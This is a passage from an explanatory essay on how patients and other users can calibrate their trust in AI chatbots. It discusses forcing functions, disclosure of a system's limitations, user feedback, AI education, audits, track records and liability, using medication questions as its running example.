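The standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that every major chatbot platform carries such a warning and that users still often accept wrong answers uncritically.

### Explanations and forced reflection

If the chatbot explains why two tablets are safe together, the patient could check the explanation for flaws. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report that explanations had done little to stop people following wrong advice. They suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the system. An explanation can then increase trust regardless of its content.

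Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call such steps "cognitive forcing functions". Buçinca and colleagues tested three such functions with 199 people, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, some of them wrong.

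Two groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these also saw the system's confidence when it was unsure. Three other groups each faced a forcing step. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and the third had to answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. A sixth group had no AI help.

The forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with the simpler designs, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose designs by user preference would tend to discard the most effective ones. The steps were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can make a task more tiring, worsen performance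 and reduce trust.

Not every step that worked in the meal experiment would help the patient. Most people have some idea which foods are high in carbohydrates, but she has no useful first guess about a drug interaction. A checklist would suit her better. Before answering, the chatbot could require her to list her other medicines and say whether she has ever had a stroke and whether she plans to drive tonight. This would slow her down and give the chatbot facts it needs.

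But people can complete a compulsory step without thinking. Islam and colleagues built a literature-review system that does not move on until a researcher has made a decision about its draft, yet some people who tried it were still willing to skip further checks.

### Telling users about a system's limitations

Ventura and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In October 2025, a representative sample of 418 UK adults reviewed the skin-cancer system's predictions about 15 lesions. They saw each lesion with the two scores and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

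The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw examples in which the system was confident, examples in which it was not, or one of each. The last saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Only this last group's trust in individual predictions differed significantly from that of the group without examples, at 73 compared with 67. Disclosing a weakness may have made the system's makers seem honest. But the group that saw one example of each kind was in between, at about 71, and did not differ significantly from either, so the extra trust may have come from receiving more information of any sort.

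It is also unclear whether the higher trust was better calibrated. The researchers compared trust with six measures of the system's performance, and disclosing the weakness significantly changed the gap between trust and performance in only three. On a general questionnaire about the system, the difference in trust disappeared once they controlled for participants' background, including how trusting they already were.

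Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introduction accounted for a further 3%. Part of this contrast comes from how the gap is calculated. The system performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied from set to set even if everyone had rated their trust at 70. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction for a further 5%.

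A survey of earlier research by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), which Ventura and colleagues cite, found that studies differ so much in their remedies and measures that their results are often hard to compare. One experiment with skin lesions does show that developers shouldn't assume a warning will lower trust, but it isn't enough to establish which kind of disclosure works best for medicines.

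### Feedback and teaching

Ventura and colleagues found no sign that participants' trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because the researchers did not tell participants which predictions were right. A patient who uses a chatbot for years may be in the same position. If she takes two tablets that interact badly and the only effect is poor sleep, she may never connect it to the tablets.

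Feedback on a user's past decisions could help her calibrate her trust. Users A and B in the earlier table got equally many answers right, but A followed the system too often and B too rarely. A general warning to be careful would help A but might harm B, whereas individual feedback could show each of them what to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones holds that whether a person's trust is justified depends partly on how good she tends to be at trusting. Few people know how good they are at this, since people rarely keep a record of whom they trusted and how it turned out.

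Such feedback takes work to produce because somebody has to find out the right answers. Errors may also be too rare to learn from. If the chatbot is 95% accurate and the patient asks 40 questions a year, she will see about two errors. An app could give her practice questions with known answers, include more chatbot mistakes than usual, and show her afterwards which ones she accepted. It would have to disclose the higher error rate, or she might start to distrust the chatbot's ordinary answers.

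Schools could also teach people how AI systems work. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) argues that forming calibrated trust is fundamentally a problem of learning. In one of its lessons, pupils sort cards of animals by their features, draw the sorting rules as a branching diagram and then write the rules as a program. They begin by using a finished game, then modify it and finally make their own. At each stage they must explain why the system behaves as it does.

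Few lessons go this far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. In almost 60% of the activities on programs that learn from labelled examples, students only used a model without seeing it, by pressing buttons or putting a finished model to work.

Haritz and colleagues base their case for the approach on existing research, not on a trial of their own. A lesson about sorting animals might help the patient understand how a program can learn a mistaken rule, but she wouldn't learn from it how often her chatbot is wrong about blood pressure tablets. Learning about AI may also reduce trust in reliable and unreliable systems alike. Haritz and colleagues cite evidence that people who know more about AI tend to have less trust in systems whose workings they can't see, which is an improvement only if they trusted those systems too much before.

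Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that forcing functions, which add a step at the moment of decision, improve the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases does. Someone can understand a bias and still not think of it when she is tired and wants to take a tablet and go to bed.

### Training a feeling that cannot be willed

The patient may accept that her chatbot is unreliable and still feel at ease with it. One piece of information may be enough to change a belief. If a pharmacist shows her that the chatbot missed several dangerous drug combinations last month, she can conclude at once that it is less reliable than she thought. But her ease developed over hundreds of pleasant conversations, and it may persist because the next conversation will be pleasant too.

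Her ease also sustains itself through affective looping. Because she feels that she is in good hands, she may skim over a strange sentence in the chatbot's reply and miss a reason to feel otherwise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can cultivate trust by choosing what to pay attention to and which situations to enter, whether trust is a belief or an emotion. They can't simply decide to feel differently. Someone who says "I wish I could trust you" already wants to trust, but evidently that isn't enough.

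The patient who was once humiliated in a pharmacy, and can't trust a new pharmacist although she knows he is careful, might begin by asking him something she can check in the leaflet, such as whether to take the tablets with food. If he is right and treats her kindly, she can ask about something more important next time. Alfano and Huijts (2020), in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, recommend such small tests to people who are able to take the risk, because the tests let them learn what someone is like before they have much to lose. This may be slow, especially for people who have lost trust in almost everyone after a trauma.

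This method could also lead her to trust a fraud. If she looks only for signs in the pharmacist's favour, she will probably find some, whether or not he is trustworthy. She should decide before each visit what would count against him. For example, she could write down that a careful pharmacist will ask about her other medicines, and then see whether he does.

A patient who is too comfortable with her chatbot could ask it to leave out the pleasantries, so that she responds only to the content. She could also keep a list of its worst mistakes and reread it before asking about a new medicine. Mistakes about her own tablets would probably affect her feelings more than a statistic about other people's.

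### Correcting prejudiced distrust

Prejudice needs a different kind of correction. The patient who discounted a pharmacist's warning because of his accent could practise humble trust, which some philosophers call "corrective trust". She could ask what she would have done if a pharmacist with the same licence but without the accent had given the same warning, and do that.

She doesn't have to feel at ease with him first. If she puts off taking the cold remedy and goes back to him with her next question, she will gain experience she would have missed by acting on her distrust. This takes deliberate reflection, which externalist accounts of justified trust don't require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes these accounts because they don't encourage people to examine distrust that may be biased.

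Not all distrust between social groups is prejudice. Alfano and Huijts stress that people can reasonably distrust institutions that have neglected or betrayed them. Telling a patient to correct her distrust of a hospital would be insulting and dangerous if the hospital has a record of dismissing pain in patients like her. The hospital would first have to change and then find a way to show that it has changed.

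### Audits, track records and liability

An auditor can test the chatbot on thousands of combinations of medicines, which the patient can't do herself. Alfano and Huijts call her reliance on the auditor's judgement "vicarious" trust. They think it is often reasonable because people who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging competence in others. An auditor can go further and vouch for the system, which in their sense means making himself accountable if it fails.

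How much the patient learns from an audit depends on how often unsafe systems pass. Suppose half of all health chatbots are safe enough for questions like hers. If an auditor passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, a chatbot that passes is 90% likely to be safe. A lenient auditor might pass 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones, in which case a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 54%. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient.

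Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 requires companies to undergo audits, so a company that fears the result can't avoid one. How much an audit helps the patient depends on what the auditors examine. They could confirm that a company had followed all its own safety procedures without themselves testing any combination of medicines.

Published track records would let the patient, or a journalist acting for many patients, examine the results directly, but an overall figure could mislead them. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its chatbot answered 990 of 1,000 questions about medicines correctly. If 100 of the questions concerned dangerous combinations, and all ten errors were false reassurances about them, the chatbot missed one danger in ten. The company should report those cases separately and start a new record when it replaces the model.

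Liability can make a company care about errors that its customers would never notice. Suppose a fault in a company's medical chatbot will do $50,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, or $5 million in total, and correcting it would cost $2 million. If only ten of those patients can prove what happened and recover their losses, the company will pay $500,000, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Correcting the fault saves the company money only if more than 40 patients can recover their losses. Keeping records of the chatbot's answers to each patient would help more claims succeed. But fear of claims could also lead the company to add a warning to every answer, and patients then couldn't use the warnings to identify the less reliable answers.

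Companies can't make up for weak checks by insisting on their good intentions. Alfano and Huijts describe research on plans to store carbon dioxide underground, which found that people trusted an organisation less when its arguments didn't match the motives they expected it to have. A company that gave environmental reasons was less convincing than one that gave economic reasons. By the same logic, a chatbot company might do better to tell the patient that errors would cost it money than to tell her how much it cares.

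The same research found that people trusted decision-makers more when the public had a say alongside industry and environmental groups. Patients' organisations could similarly help choose an audit's questions, and might think of the messy ones that real patients ask. However, these studies measured whether trust went up, not whether the decision-makers deserved it. Consultation that changes nothing may win trust for a while and then destroy it when people find out. Alfano and Huijts share O'Neill's goal, since they want to "fine-tune" trust rather than maximise it.

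Developers can also say what kind of trust they want from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that people can reasonably depend on an AI system for information they can't check, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the system is reliable and their trust is sensitive to whether it is. It also asks Claude not to encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also need support from other people.

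These conditions are close to what tracking requires. But they are the stated aims of a company that earns money when people use its product, so they are not evidence of how Claude treats a patient who asks about her tablets. Outsiders can still test whether Claude's behavior matches these aims. For example, an auditor could ask Claude about combinations of medicines that it often gets wrong and count how often it sends the patient to a pharmacist.
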